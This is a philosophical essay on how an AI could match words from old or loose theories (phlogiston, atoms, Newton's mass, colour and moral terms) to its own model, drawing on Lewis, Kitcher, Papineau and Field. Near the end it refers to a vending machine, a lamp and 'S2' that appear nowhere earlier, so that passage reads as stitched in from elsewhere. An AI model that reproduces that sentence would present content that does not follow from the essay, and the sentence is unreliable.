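An AI that searches its concepts for one that fits our definition of harm may find only a close match, and someone then has to decide whether it is close enough. Scientists have often had to make the same decision about their own terms. Chemists once explained fire by a substance called phlogiston, which they defined as what burning bodies give off. They also thought of atoms as pieces of matter that nothing can divide. Nothing fits either description exactly, yet we say that phlogiston doesn't exist and that atoms do, even though they can be split. An AI with an accurate model of chemistry would find no exact match for either word, so it needs some other basis for treating them differently.

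### What became of the two words

As Kitcher (1978) describes it in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change*, the phlogiston theory explained a good deal. It held that burning wood released phlogiston into the air and left ash, and that a heated metal also released it and left a powder called a calx. In this theory, a flame in a closed jar went out because air could absorb only so much phlogiston. The theory grew out of the work of Georg Stahl, who defined phlogiston as whatever burning bodies emit.

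But no single substance comes out of everything that burns. Wood gives off carbon dioxide and steam, while a hot metal takes in oxygen and gives off nothing, so the calx weighs more than the metal did. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, by the philosopher Hasok Chang, notes that arguments against the theory have relied on such weight comparisons since Antoine Lavoisier, whose oxygen theory replaced it.

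Nothing plays phlogiston's main role, but atoms fit nearly all of their original definition. In the early 1800s John Dalton held that each element has its own kind of atom, that atoms combine in simple whole-number ratios, and that nothing can divide them. Physicists later divided them, but what they divided were still the smallest pieces that chemistry can separate, with a different kind for each element, and they still combined in the ratios Dalton expected.

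### How near is near enough?

Lewis let a theory's names refer to things that nearly fit the theory, which he called a near-realization, because he said scientific theories are often nearly realized but rarely realized exactly. In 1972 he required that one list of things come nearer to fitting than any other and that it come near enough, but he didn't say how near that was. He thought near-realization was easy to understand but hard to analyse. The word "mass" may have two equally near fits, which raises a separate problem.

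*How to Define Theoretical Terms* suggests a way to do without the notion. Let T be Dalton's theory. We look for a slightly weaker theory T′, which T implies but which doesn't imply T, such that the lists that fit T′ exactly are the ones that nearly fit T. We then say that T′ is the theory that really introduced the word "atom", and we get Dalton's theory back by adding a further hypothesis H:

T = T′ & H

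For atoms, T′ contains the claims about elements and ratios, and H is the claim that nothing can split an atom. H is then an ordinary statement about atoms, and atoms can exist even though H turned out to be false.

This gives the right result, but we can't write T′ until we know which lists count as near. We could do the same for phlogiston by moving "burning bodies give it off" into H, but then we would have to say that phlogiston may well exist, even though nothing gives it off when it burns. So we can use the device to record a decision about which claims are essential, but not to make that decision.

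Lewis's 1972 definition seems to need no such decision, because anything that satisfies most of the platitudes meets it. Papineau (*Theory-Dependent Terms*, 1996) objects that it gives every platitude equal weight, that "more than half" is too exact a standard, and that it is hard to say how many assumptions a theory contains. For example, suppose we have five platitudes about atoms, of which three are true, and one of the two false ones is "nothing can split an atom". We could replace that one with three platitudes that together claim less, namely that nothing can split an atom of gold, of lead or of uranium. All three are false, so only three of the seven platitudes are now true, and by Lewis's definition atoms no longer exist.

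Papineau prefers the usual remedy of giving some platitudes more weight than others, and he would accept anything that gets a reasonably high score.

### Scoring atoms and phlogiston

To see how this works, let wᵢ be the weight of platitude i, and let sᵢ(x) be 1 if the platitude is true of x and 0 if it isn't. With five platitudes, the score of a candidate x is:

score(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + w₅s₅(x)

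The weights below are invented for the example and add up to 10. The candidates are the things that chemists now call atoms.

| Platitude about atoms | Weight | True of them? |
|---|---|---|
| They are the smallest parts of matter that chemistry can separate | 3 | Yes |
| Each element has its own kind | 2 | Yes |
| They combine in simple whole-number ratios | 2 | Yes |
| Nothing can split them | 2 | No |
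| All those of one element weigh the same | 1 | No |
| **Score** | | **7** |

If the AI requires a score of at least 8, it will tell us that there are no atoms. If we lower the threshold to 6, it will tell us that atoms exist but differ from what Dalton thought, because they can be split and atoms of the same element can have different weights. The AI's model of matter and its predictions are the same in both cases. Someone who hears only "there are no atoms" can't tell whether the AI disagrees with our chemistry or just has a high threshold.

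We can score phlogiston in the same way:

| Platitude about phlogiston | Weight | Oxygen | Nitrogen | Lack of oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a substance | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Burning bodies give it off to the air | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| A flame in a jar goes out when the air has absorbed all it can | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Metals contain it and their calxes don't | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Things burn better in air without it | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
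| **Score** | | **3** | **4** | **7** |

Neither gas comes close to fitting the definition of phlogiston, but the lack of oxygen, in the last column, is a problem because it can score as high as atoms. When a metal burns in a jar, it stops lacking oxygen and the air begins to lack it. If we are willing to say that the lack has passed from the metal to the air, it does almost everything phlogiston was supposed to do. This is less surprising if phlogiston theory described the causal structure of the world correctly to some extent, as Ladyman (2011) argues in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*.

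To keep the usual verdict, we have to say what sort of thing can be phlogiston. We could make the first platitude compulsory, as Lewis allowed for platitudes about the mind. Or we could restrict the candidates for every word, as Papineau does by requiring them to be natural properties or kinds. But it would be a mistake to exclude lacks altogether. Semiconductor physicists call a missing electron a "hole" and treat it as a positive charge that moves, and an AI that denied that holes exist would be of little use to them. So the designer has to choose the candidates as well as the threshold, and the right choice may differ between words.

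### When an imprecise definition does no harm

Papineau argues that most words don't need an exact threshold before an AI can use them. He sorts the assumptions that people accept about a thing into three groups: those that are definitely part of the word's definition (T_y, for "yes"), those that definitely aren't (T_n, for "no"), and those for which nothing settles the matter (T_p, for "perhaps").

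Suppose exactly one thing satisfies T_y, and it also satisfies everything in T_p. Any precise version of the definition will include all of T_y and some, all or none of T_p. That thing satisfies every such version, and nothing else does, because nothing else satisfies T_y. So the word refers to the same thing whichever version we choose, and we don't need to choose one.

Papineau's example is the assumption that atoms have nuclei. Nothing settles whether this is part of what "atom" means, but all the atoms around us have nuclei, so the word refers to the same things either way. It could make a difference in hypothetical cases. If some particles behaved like atoms in every chemical reaction but were the same all the way through, would they be atoms? Papineau thinks this may have no definite answer, and that science doesn't need one.

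The same reasoning explains how people with different lists of platitudes about something, such as water, can refer to the same thing. That thing only has to satisfy each person's maximal definition and be the only thing that satisfies each person's minimal one.

The imprecision starts to matter when we discover that something in T_p is false. Before relativity, for example, every shortest path between two points seemed to obey Euclid's geometry, so nobody had to decide whether a straight line must do so or only has to be the shortest path. We then learned that shortest paths in physical space don't obey Euclid's geometry. According to Papineau, our earlier use of the words doesn't settle whether physical space has no straight lines or has straight lines that are not Euclidean. We have to refine the definition, and no fact about space determines how.

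The existence of beliefs could become doubtful in this way. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that if the mind works like certain networks of simple connected units, there are no beliefs, because no state in such a mind has the internal causal structure that people expect of beliefs. Papineau doubts that our minds work like these networks. But if they do, he thinks it may be indeterminate whether we have beliefs, because nothing settles whether that structure is part of the definition of a belief.

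Atoms and phlogiston differ on this account too. The claim that burning bodies give off phlogiston is surely in T_y, so its failure settled that phlogiston doesn't exist. The claim that atoms can't be split was at most in T_p, so when it failed, chemists could keep the word "atom", as they did, or drop it. Papineau compares electricity with caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. Scientists made much the same mistake about both, thinking they were fluids that flowed between bodies, but we now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't.

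Papineau suspects that the explanation is partly social. Scientists who want to be seen as continuing a tradition keep its words, while those who want to break with it say that the things it described never existed. He doesn't think this makes science less objective, since the only thing left to decide is how to use a word. If he is right, an AI couldn't work out from physics alone that it should say electricity exists and caloric doesn't. It would also have to learn how people decided to use those words.

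Papineau describes a test that an AI could use for words that nobody has yet had to decide about. We ask people what they would say if an assumption turned out to be false. If they would say that the thing doesn't exist, the assumption is in T_y. If they would say that it exists but isn't as they had thought, the assumption is in T_n. If they don't know what they would say, it is in T_p. People may be poor at predicting what they would say, but the AI can still learn from their uncertainty that a plain yes or no would settle something its users haven't settled.

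### Priestley's mice

It seems safe to conclude that "phlogiston" names nothing, but this causes trouble for other words defined in terms of it. Joseph Priestley, the theory's best-known defender, heated the red calx of mercury and obtained mercury and a gas. According to his theory, the calx had turned into metal by taking phlogiston from the air, so he called the gas "dephlogisticated air". Mice did well in it, and Priestley reported that after he breathed some himself, his chest felt "peculiarly light and easy" for some time.

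Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" was oxygen. The name was short for the substance we get by removing phlogiston from air, and if there is no phlogiston, there is no such substance. But it would be odd to say that Priestley was talking about nothing when he described the gas in his own lungs. Henry Cavendish exploded "inflammable air", which is hydrogen, with dephlogisticated air and obtained water, and he too seems to have discovered something true.

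To solve this, Kitcher assigns a reference to each use of the expression separately. His example is Eustacia Evergreen, a millionaire who hires an impostor to live her public life. The impostor's new neighbours use the name "Eustacia" for both women without realizing it. When a neighbour promises to introduce a guest to the famous Eustacia Evergreen, he refers to the millionaire. When the neighbour says that Eustacia has invited everyone skiing, he refers to the impostor, who issued the invitation.

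When Priestley concluded from his theory that the gas left after heating the calx must be dephlogisticated, his words got their reference from Stahl's description and so referred to nothing, but when he reported on the mice, they got it from his encounter with the gas and so referred to oxygen. To tell such uses apart, Kitcher asks which hypothesis best explains why the speaker said what he did. He favors hypotheses that connect the speaker's beliefs, his desires and the world in ways as much like our own as possible. He calls the set of events that can give an expression its reference in a community the expression's reference potential. Even "phlogiston" sometimes referred to hydrogen, because Priestley and Richard Kirwan believed for a time that inflammable air (hydrogen) *was* phlogiston, and they used the word when they recorded its properties.

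A single use of a term can depend on both sources, which makes its reference difficult to settle. Suppose Priestley had written that dephlogisticated air keeps a candle burning because it has room for more phlogiston. The first half of the sentence reports what he saw, and the second explains it by Stahl's theory. It isn't obvious that either source explains his words better. Kitcher allows that we may sometimes be unable to tell what a use refers to, but he thinks we can at least list the possibilities. A list would be enough for an AI that can give an answer for each possibility.

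Someone who prefers Lewis's method might say that "dephlogisticated air" has a near-realization. Oxygen comes from heating the red calx of mercury, keeps candles burning and is good for mice. It fails only the platitude that we get it by removing phlogiston from air. This account is simpler than Kitcher's and gives the right answer about the mice. But Lewis defined all of a theory's terms together, so a search for dephlogisticated air has to find phlogiston too. If the search fails because nothing is phlogiston, it won't find oxygen either. To avoid this, we would have to split the theory and give "dephlogisticated air" its own definition. A designer who defines all of an old theory's terms together will therefore miss some of what its supporters discovered.

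Neither approach gives a reason to say phlogiston exists, but both show that an AI can't reject every sentence containing the word. On Kitcher's account, the AI also has to know how the asker came to use the word. A student who has just read about the mice and asks whether dephlogisticated air is safe to breathe is asking about oxygen. If she asks how to get the phlogiston out of the air in her room, "phlogiston" doesn't refer to anything.

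### The original theory or the current one?

Scientists abandoned Priestley's theory, but they revise most theories rather than abandon them. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* ends with the question of whether to define a word by the theory that introduced it or by the version we accept now, and Lewis found a drawback to each option.

If we define "atom" by the current version of atomic theory, we can easily say that atoms exist and can be split, because current physics describes them that way. But the meaning of "atom" then changes whenever physicists revise the theory. Lewis found this very strange, since the meaning would change all the time without anyone noticing or having trouble communicating. Even if each change were too small to count as a change of meaning, enough of them could add up to one. Two physicists who disagreed slightly about the value of a constant would also mean different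 things by their words, when we want to say that they disagree about the same thing. And the phlogiston theory has no current version, so it is unclear which version should define "phlogiston".

Feyerabend (1962), in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, had welcomed such changes of meaning. One example was impetus, an inner force that was supposed to keep a moving body going. Newton's momentum has the same measure as impetus, but it isn't a force, and in Newton's theory no force acts on a body moving steadily through empty space. Feyerabend concluded that we can't define impetus in Newton's terms and should give up the old concept. He thought everyday language also contained hidden theories, and that when these conflict with a better theory, we should either abandon the old way of speaking or keep it entirely separate. An AI that followed this advice would answer in the terms of its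 own model, and we would have to learn them, which is what we hoped to avoid by asking in our own terms.

If we define a word by the original version of the theory instead, its meaning stays fixed, so Dalton and a modern physicist disagree about the same things. But this works only if we allow near-realizations, because once we have corrected a theory, even slightly, we no longer believe that anything fits the original exactly. Defining words this way also means that the most competent speakers may not know what their words mean. A historian of physics may know more about the meaning of "electron" than a working physicist, who knows most about electrons themselves. If we all forgot the history, we could all be wrong about the meaning of a word we use every day. Lewis compared this to the causal-chain account of names such as "Moses".

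Lewis declined to choose. He hoped the truth lay somewhere in between but said he did not know what an intermediate position would look like.

For a theory everyone has given up, the original version has a clear advantage because it specifies what we are denying when we say there is no phlogiston. For a theory still in use, the right version may depend on who is asking. If a historian asks an AI what Dalton meant when he said atoms can't be split, a definition from current physics would make his claim absurd. A student who asks how power stations split atoms needs the current definition.

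### What the AI could say

When nothing fits a word exactly, the AI could mislead people by answering "no". That is a good answer to "Is there such a thing as phlogiston?" But if someone asks whether any phlogiston is left in a heap of ash, "no" is both true and what a believer in phlogiston would expect, since on that theory ash is what remains when the phlogiston has gone. The asker would become more confident in the theory. If he asked whether a nail contains any atoms, and the AI had a high threshold for fit, "no" would mislead him much more, because he might conclude that iron could be divided forever and still be iron.

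The AI could instead say that the question assumes something false. This is the best reply to the question about the ash, and to someone who asks how much phlogiston a log contains, since even "none" would suggest that another log might have some. But it is a poor reply to the student who wants to know whether mice can live in dephlogisticated air. Although her question assumes something false about where the gas came from, rejecting it might lead her to think that Priestley had imagined the gas. The policy would also be tiresome if the AI applied it strictly, because many useful questions contain a small mistake.

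The AI could instead answer about the nearest fit and state the mismatch. It could tell the student that the gas is oxygen and that mice do well in it, although Priestley didn't make it by removing anything from air. It could tell the man with the nail that the nail contains roughly 50 billion trillion atoms, and that atoms can be split, though not by chemistry. In both cases the mismatch is easy to state and makes little difference to what the person asking wanted to know.

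This kind of answer becomes dangerous when even the nearest fit is poor. Suppose a man wants his fire to burn better and asks whether he should remove the phlogiston from the room. If the AI decides that oxygen is the nearest fit, it will warn him that his fire would go out, but if it decides on a lack of oxygen, it will tell him to go ahead. Adding that phlogiston was supposed to be a substance that fires give off wouldn't help him see why the two answers are opposite. It would be more useful to tell him that phlogiston doesn't exist and that he should open a window to let in more oxygen.

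Papineau also asks whether there are no witches or whether witches exist but lack magic powers. Suppose someone in a village where people still fear witches asks an AI whether his neighbour is one. She lives alone, gathers herbs and quarrels with everybody, so she may fit most of the local platitudes about witches. If the AI says "yes, except that she has no magic powers", it describes the mismatch correctly but may put her life in danger. The villagers care whether someone is a witch only because of the powers, so the AI should say that she isn't a witch and that nobody is.

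If the AI can't tell which platitudes matter to the person asking, it can sometimes avoid the disputed word, as a Ramsey sentence does. Asked whether atoms exist, the AI could say that every element is made of tiny pieces that chemical reactions don't break up but other processes can. This is true whatever the threshold and whichever version of the theory defines "atom". But such answers get long quickly, especially if words like "element" and "chemical" need replacing too. And a pupil who has to mark "atoms exist" true or false still wouldn't know which to choose.

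## Mass and colour, where more than one thing fits

Some words have two or more good matches. Newton's "mass" fits two quantities in modern physics about equally well, and an AI that picks the wrong one can give a wrong answer about a fast-moving body. "Red" and "yellow" have a similar problem if we define them only by how the colours relate to one another.

### Why Lewis expected a single match

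In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis reluctantly adopted the rule that if several lists of things fit a theory, its names refer to nothing. The alternative, when two lists fit equally well, was to let the names refer to the members of one of them, but the choice would be arbitrary. Lewis disliked both options, because we seem to understand the words of a true theory without making any arbitrary choice. He also thought that both conceded too much to instrumentalists, who regard a theory as merely a device for making predictions.

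It is therefore reasonable to count a theory with several realizations as false only if scientists can expect to avoid such theories. Otherwise, the rule would make every theory false. Lewis saw nothing in the way scientists propose theories to suggest that they don't hope for exactly one realization, and he knew of no good reason why they shouldn't.

Some philosophers thought this hope was extravagant. Strengthening a theory seems to make the meaning of its words clearer, and we can always strengthen it further, so it may seem that we can approach a single realization but never reach it. Lewis replied that strengthening a theory reduces the risk of several realizations, but the weaker theory may already have only one. Similarly, a witness who adds details to her description of a thief makes it less likely that two people fit, but her original description may already have fitted only one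 person.

In 1967, John Winnie published a proof that scientific theories always have more than one realization. The proof changes what some of the old words mean when they apply to the new things. Suppose a theory introduces the words "proton" and "electron" and includes the statement that protons are heavier than electrons. If we swap the two kinds of particle, the statement becomes false. But we can make it true again by letting "heavier than" mean "lighter than" for particles and keep its usual meaning for stones and loaves, so nothing we say about stones or loaves has to change.

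Lewis accepted the proof but denied that it produces realizations in his sense. "Heavier than" is an O-term, so we understood it before anyone proposed the theory, and it means the same for particles as for stones. He called such terms "mixed" because they apply both to observable things and to things the theory introduces. Winnie's proof threatens Lewis's view only if a theory has no mixed O-terms, and Lewis thought they were everywhere. Without any O-terms he would have had no reply, since the mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 that a definition describing only a pattern of relations fits any collection with enough things in it.

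Lewis's reply is convincing for people, because nobody thinks that "heavier" reverses its meaning for small things, but an AI's designer can't assume this about the AI. Suppose he looks for "heavier than" in the model by testing candidates on stones and loaves. A relation that ranks everything by weight will pass, but so will one that ranks stones and loaves by weight and reverses the order for particles. Unless he also tests the candidates on much smaller things, he may be unable to rule out Winnie's extra realizations.

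Lewis regarded his rule as a claim about how we use language, and described a test for it. Suppose people accept a theory and then come to believe that several lists of things fit it. If they call the theory false, Lewis is right about what its words meant. If they call it true, Carnap is right that the words refer to the members of one of the lists. If they can't decide, their language leaves the matter open, and we can adopt whichever rule is more useful.

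Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, was more relaxed about loose definitions. He wrote that we have no sharp way to tell which common opinions about colour help to define colour words, so we risk "semantic indecision", but that this is harmless within limits. He was discussing which opinions belong in a definition, so he did not withdraw his rule about several realizations. But if a definition is loose enough for two things to fit, it would be odd to call the looseness harmless and also conclude that the word names nothing.

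### Newton's word "mass"

In relativity, two quantities compete for the name "mass". A body's rest mass, m, is the mass it has according to someone moving along with it. Its relativistic mass, M, also depends on its speed. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, gives the formula, in which v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light:

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

Suppose a lump of clay with a rest mass of 1 kg passes us at 0.6 times the speed of light. Then v²/c² is 0.36, the square root of 1 − 0.36 is 0.8, and M is 1/0.8 = 1.25 kg.

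Newton's theory includes several claims about mass, and neither rest mass nor relativistic mass satisfies them all. One is that momentum is mass times velocity. If we measure speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the clay's momentum is 0.75. Relativistic mass gives this result, since 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, but rest mass gives only 0.6. Another claim is that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed. Rest mass fits this because it stays at 1 kg, but relativistic mass increases with speed.

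Suppose two such lumps collide head-on at that speed and stick together. If no energy escapes, they form a single lump at rest with a mass of 2.5 kg. According to Newton, the total mass should be the same before and after. The relativistic masses add up to 2.5 kg before the collision, but the rest masses add up to only 2 kg. The lumps' kinetic energy has turned into heat, which adds to the new lump's rest mass.

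| Newtonian statement | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| A body's mass doesn't depend on its speed | True | False |
| A collision leaves the total mass unchanged | False | True |
| Force is mass times acceleration | False | False |
| Of two bodies moving together, the one with more mass is harder to speed up | True | True |

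The familiar formula in the fourth row fails for both quantities. If we push the clay in the direction it is already moving, it resists as though its mass were about 1.95 kg.

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "mass" as an example of a word whose reference changed when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. *Meaning spaces*, by John Norton, discusses his argument as a clear statement of the view that reference is unstable. Hartry Field proposed a less drastic view in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, Newtonians partially referred to both relativistic mass and rest mass when they used the word "mass", without definitely referring to either.

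The case for this view is that what Newton said and did doesn't settle which quantity he meant by "mass". His claim about momentum favours relativistic mass, and his claim that mass doesn't vary favours rest mass. His measurements couldn't distinguish the two, because they are almost equal at ordinary speeds. For a one-tonne car at 30 metres per second, they differ by about five billionths of a gram. And if the word referred to nothing, he would have been wrong to say that the Earth has more mass than the Moon.

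Physicists today usually use "mass" to mean rest mass, and an AI that answers a physics student should do the same. Petkov quotes a letter in which Einstein said it was not proper to speak of the mass M of a moving body. The physicist Matt Strassler warns that people who think of Einstein's physics as Newton's with relativistic mass added will make all sorts of mistakes. The modern usage is a later decision about how to use the word, so it doesn't establish what Newton's word referred to in 1687, and it doesn't help a reader with an old textbook that uses "mass" both ways.

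### True on every candidate

Field also gave a rule for sentences that contain such a word. A sentence is true if it is true on every candidate for what the word refers to, false if it is false on every candidate, and neither if it is true on some and false on others.

Suppose someone who is reading Newton asks an AI three questions about the lump of clay, and wants "mass" to have Newton's meaning:

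- **Does it have more mass than a half-kilogram lump travelling beside it?** The rest masses are 1 and 0.5 kg, and the relativistic masses are 1.25 and 0.625 kg. The answer is yes on both candidates, so it is true that it has more.
- **Is its mass more than 2 kg?** Neither 1 kg nor 1.25 kg is more than 2 kg, so this is false.
- **Did its mass increase as it sped up?** Its relativistic mass rose from 1 to 1.25 kg, but its rest mass stayed the same. Newton's word doesn't settle the answer.

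The AI has to apply the rule to a whole sentence, using one candidate throughout and then the other. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is unsettled, and so is "a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed". Joined with "and", they make a false sentence, because neither candidate makes both halves true. An AI that used relativistic mass for the first half and rest mass for the second would wrongly conclude that Newton was right about both. But "the clay's mass is either 1 kg or 1.25 kg" is true on both candidates, although neither half is settled by itself.

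Claims about existence are more awkward. Whichever candidate we choose, exactly one quantity is the clay's mass, so Field's rule counts it as true that there is exactly one, even though we needed the rule only because two quantities fit the word. *Too much reference*, a paper on words that refer to more than one thing, finds that this approach causes problems with existence claims but that we can overcome them. An AI could avoid some of the confusion by talking about the word instead, saying that a body has a mass but that Newton's word "mass" fits two quantities.

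Field's rule preserves much more of Newton's physics than Lewis's does. If "mass" names nothing, even the comparison with the half-kilogram lump fails. Lewis's rule for several realizations doesn't strictly apply here, because neither quantity fits Newton's theory exactly. But for near-realizations he required one candidate to come nearer than any other, so if the two tie, "mass" still names nothing. Lewis's own test seems to count against him, because people who learn about the two quantities say that Newton was wrong about some things, not that nothing has mass.

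### Swapping red and yellow

Two candidates for mass tie because each satisfies part of the definition that the other doesn't. Colours can tie for a different reason. Michael Smith argued in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* that many platitudes about colours relate them only to one another and to the experiences they cause. If we replace all the colour words with variables, as Lewis's method requires, we may be unable to tell which variable replaced "red". Philosophers call this the permutation problem.

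Three colours are enough to show how it works. Suppose an AI's model of surfaces contains three unlabelled hues, A, B and C, with B between A and C. We want to match them to "red", "orange" and "yellow". There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to do this:

| Red | Orange | Yellow | Is orange between red and yellow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | Yes |
| C | B | A | Yes |
| A | C | B | No |
| B | C | A | No |
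| B | A | C | No |
| C | A | B | No |

The platitude that orange lies between red and yellow rules out four candidates. We can't use it to decide between the first two, because it remains true if we swap red and yellow.

We can't tell red from yellow by the experiences they cause if the AI has to find those experiences too. Lewis put platitudes about these experiences at the centre of the common theory of colour. One is that when a red thing is before someone's eyes in normal conditions, it typically causes an experience of red. There are six ways to match the colours and six ways to match the experiences, which makes 36 combinations. The platitudes require the experiences to be matched in the same way as the colours, which leaves six, and orange's place in the middle reduces these to two. If we swap red with yellow and the experience of red with the experience of yellow, all of these platitudes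 are still true.

A fact about something other than colour can determine which hue is red and which is yellow. Ripe tomatoes are red, so if we have already found tomatoes in the model, and the model implies that ripe ones have hue A, then red is A and yellow is C. One such fact is enough because orange is in the middle, so identifying red also identifies yellow.

### Right and wrong

Smith raised the problem mainly to criticize Jackson's account of moral words, which defines them the way Lewis defined words for mental states. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, divide what people commonly believe about morality into three groups. Input clauses connect nonmoral facts with moral ones, such as "inflicting suffering is bad". Internal role clauses connect moral facts with each other, for example that what is best is always permissible. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with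 behaviour, for example that people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

If T is the whole of this common theory and xᵢ is the variable that replaces "rightness", their definition is:

y is right ↔ ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (y has xᵢ & T[x₁ … xₙ])

In words, an act is right if it has the property that fills the place of rightness in the theory. The formula requires only that at least one list of properties fits, whereas Lewis's definitions require exactly one. The difference matters if the theory remains true when we swap the properties that fill the places of rightness and wrongness. An act with either property is then both right and wrong, because one list puts that property in the place of rightness and the other puts it in the place of wrongness. Under Lewis's definitions, no act would be right or wrong, because two lists fit.

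Jackson and Pettit's input clauses are the natural reply to Smith. We can recognize suffering without using moral words, so "inflicting suffering is bad" helps tell the moral terms apart, as the fact about tomatoes does for colour terms. The output clauses help too, since people tend to do what they believe is right and avoid what they believe is wrong. Exchanging right and wrong in the list would reverse both kinds of clause.

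A defender of Smith could answer that moral examples are less secure than the example of tomatoes. Killing is only typically wrong, and it is hard to state the exceptions without words such as "unjustified" or "innocent". If these are moral words, the definition has to replace them with variables too, so they can't help fix what other moral words mean. This weakens many input clauses, but a complete swap of right and wrong still seems impossible, because even the loosest clauses about suffering and killing would count heavily against it.

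A more serious possibility is that two properties both fit most of what we believe about rightness, perhaps producing the most happiness and obeying rules that everyone could accept. Saving a drowning child has both properties, and torturing people for fun has neither. But punishing a man known to be innocent to stop a riot could have one without the other.

Jackson and Pettit hope that moral argument will lead us to agree on one improved theory, which they call mature folk morality. They think moral words get their meanings from that theory, so each word could have a single referent even though we disagree now. But they allow that we may instead end up with several consistent theories that agree on many points, and that there may be "a degree of indeterminacy". Some apparent disagreements would then be merely verbal, because the two sides would mean different things by "right".

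Many philosophers find this hard to accept. In a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagine people whose moral words track a different property from ours. Most readers judge that we would still disagree with those people about how to act, rather than just mean different things by the same words. Jackson and Pettit reply that every theory of moral language faces the question of whether two people mean the same thing. We have to study how people talk to find out whether "moralno dobro" in Croatian means "morally good". That is true, but it doesn't make the idea that two people arguing about the innocent man are both right in their own sense any more plausible.

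### Breaking the tie

One way to break a tie is to add platitudes. The platitude that a strong yellow is lighter than a strong red would prevent the swap even if the AI knew nothing about tomatoes, provided it had found "lighter" in its model.

Adding platitudes can also settle which of two closely related properties a colour is. A surface looks red because of how much light it reflects at each wavelength, and it reflects light that way because of its microscopic structure. Either could be "the property that makes people see red". But as Lewis points out, surfaces with different structures can reflect light in the same way. If red were the structure, what we think of as one shade would be many different properties. The platitude that a tomato and a car can be the same shade is therefore a reason to identify red with reflectance.

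Adding platitudes can't help with Newton's "mass" in this way, because his claims conflict. We can only give some more weight than others, and someone who cares about collisions may weight them differently from someone who cares about measurements by different observers.

Examples are often easier to provide. Johnston's *How To Speak of The Colors* lists several core beliefs about canary yellow. One is that some of the things we take to be perfect examples of it, such as certain canaries, really are canary yellow. Another is that a thing's being canary yellow sometimes explains why we have the experience we do. A third is that the shade has a unique place in the network of similarities and differences among shades. The first belief connects the shade with canaries, which the AI can identify without already knowing about colour.

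An example helps us choose between candidates only if they disagree about it. The objects in Newton's examples all moved so slowly that their rest mass and relativistic mass were practically the same. In ethics, serious candidates tend to agree on the examples that everyone accepts, such as torture for fun, and people argue about the examples that would separate the candidates. People also know different examples of the same concept. Someone who has never seen a tomato can use "red" correctly if she has seen blood, so an AI shouldn't require any particular example.

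Even a long list of examples leaves some strange candidates for what a word refers to. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone first examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't tell from the examples which property the word "green" refers to. Hilary Putnam made a more general argument that reference is indeterminate because, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, any theory has models that its users did not intend.

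Lewis's solution, developed in the 1980s, was that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another, as two electrons do by having the same charge. Grue things have much less in common. Lewis thought that if several properties fit our use of a word equally well, the word refers to the most natural one. *Theoretical Terms in Mathematical Physics* (2013), a blog post about how we can understand the language of advanced physics, concludes that explaining this will almost certainly require natural properties.

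*Meaning spaces* helps explain why the restriction is useful. Norton argues that reference is unstable only when a word's possible referents lie densely together. Chemical elements are sparse, since there is nothing between hydrogen and helium, so a fairly rough description can pick one out. If we admit every property that anyone could define, including grue, the possibilities become dense almost everywhere, but requiring naturalness makes them sparse again.

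The main objection is that we have no independent way to find out which properties are natural. Putnam complained that adding "words refer to natural properties" only adds another sentence that someone could misinterpret. Lewis replied that words refer to natural properties where they can, whether or not we say so. Even if he is right, the designer of an AI still has to state this rule to the AI. He might tell it to prefer whatever has the shortest description in its own code, but the result would depend on the code. Something is "bleen" if it is blue and first examined before 2030, or green and not examined by then. If the AI's basic quantities are grue and bleen, then green needs a longer description than grue, because green things are grue if first examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

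Naturalness can also favour the wrong candidate. A particular microscopic structure is probably more natural than the range of reflectances we call red, but "red" doesn't refer to the structure. Naturalness also doesn't prevent the swap of red and yellow, since neither hue seems more natural than the other. For mass, it may favour the rest mass, which is the same for every observer, though a Newtonian could reply that the quantity that gives the right momentum is just as fundamental.

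In ethics, *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) similarly proposes that moral words refer to "moral kinds" much as "water" refers to a natural kind. What counts as good then doesn't depend on people's particular beliefs, so people with very different moral views can still disagree about the same thing. But it is much less clear how we could discover a moral kind than how chemists discovered that water is H₂O. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) grants that one community's moral words may pick out more natural properties than another's, but argues that the underlying problem concerns action rather than truth or reference. Even if "right" turned out to name the most natural candidate, we could still ask whether to do what is right in that sense.

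### Answering with several candidates

An AI has to keep searching after the first match, or it can't notice when candidates disagree. It then has to use the tie-breakers to discard candidates that nobody could have meant. If it kept the list that swaps red and yellow, Field's rule would leave "ripe tomatoes are red" unsettled. If it kept grue, it couldn't tell us whether emeralds first examined in 2031 will be green. For the vending machine, setting the lamp by hand likewise removed a false candidate before anyone asked about S2.

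If the remaining candidates all give the same answer, the AI should give that answer. Someone who asks whether the Earth has more mass than the Moon doesn't need to hear about relativity. The AI can therefore answer many questions before anyone has settled what "mass" means.

If the candidates disagree, the AI should usually report the split in terms the person can use. For the clay, it could say, "Its rest mass is 1 kg, but if you mean the quantity you multiply by velocity to get momentum, that is 1.25 kg." This is more useful than calling the answer indeterminate and safer than choosing one number. Taking a vote would be a mistake, because nine of ten candidates might favour "yes" but be slight variations on one idea, and the AI could make the majority larger by listing more of them.

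When a list of answers would be long, or the person probably has one meaning in mind, it is better for the AI to ask what they mean. Lewis describes a brown area on a television screen that is made up of coloured dots, none of them brown. If someone points at the screen and asks what colour that is, the AI could see both a brown patch and a blue dot in that direction. She will know which one she means, so the AI can ask her.

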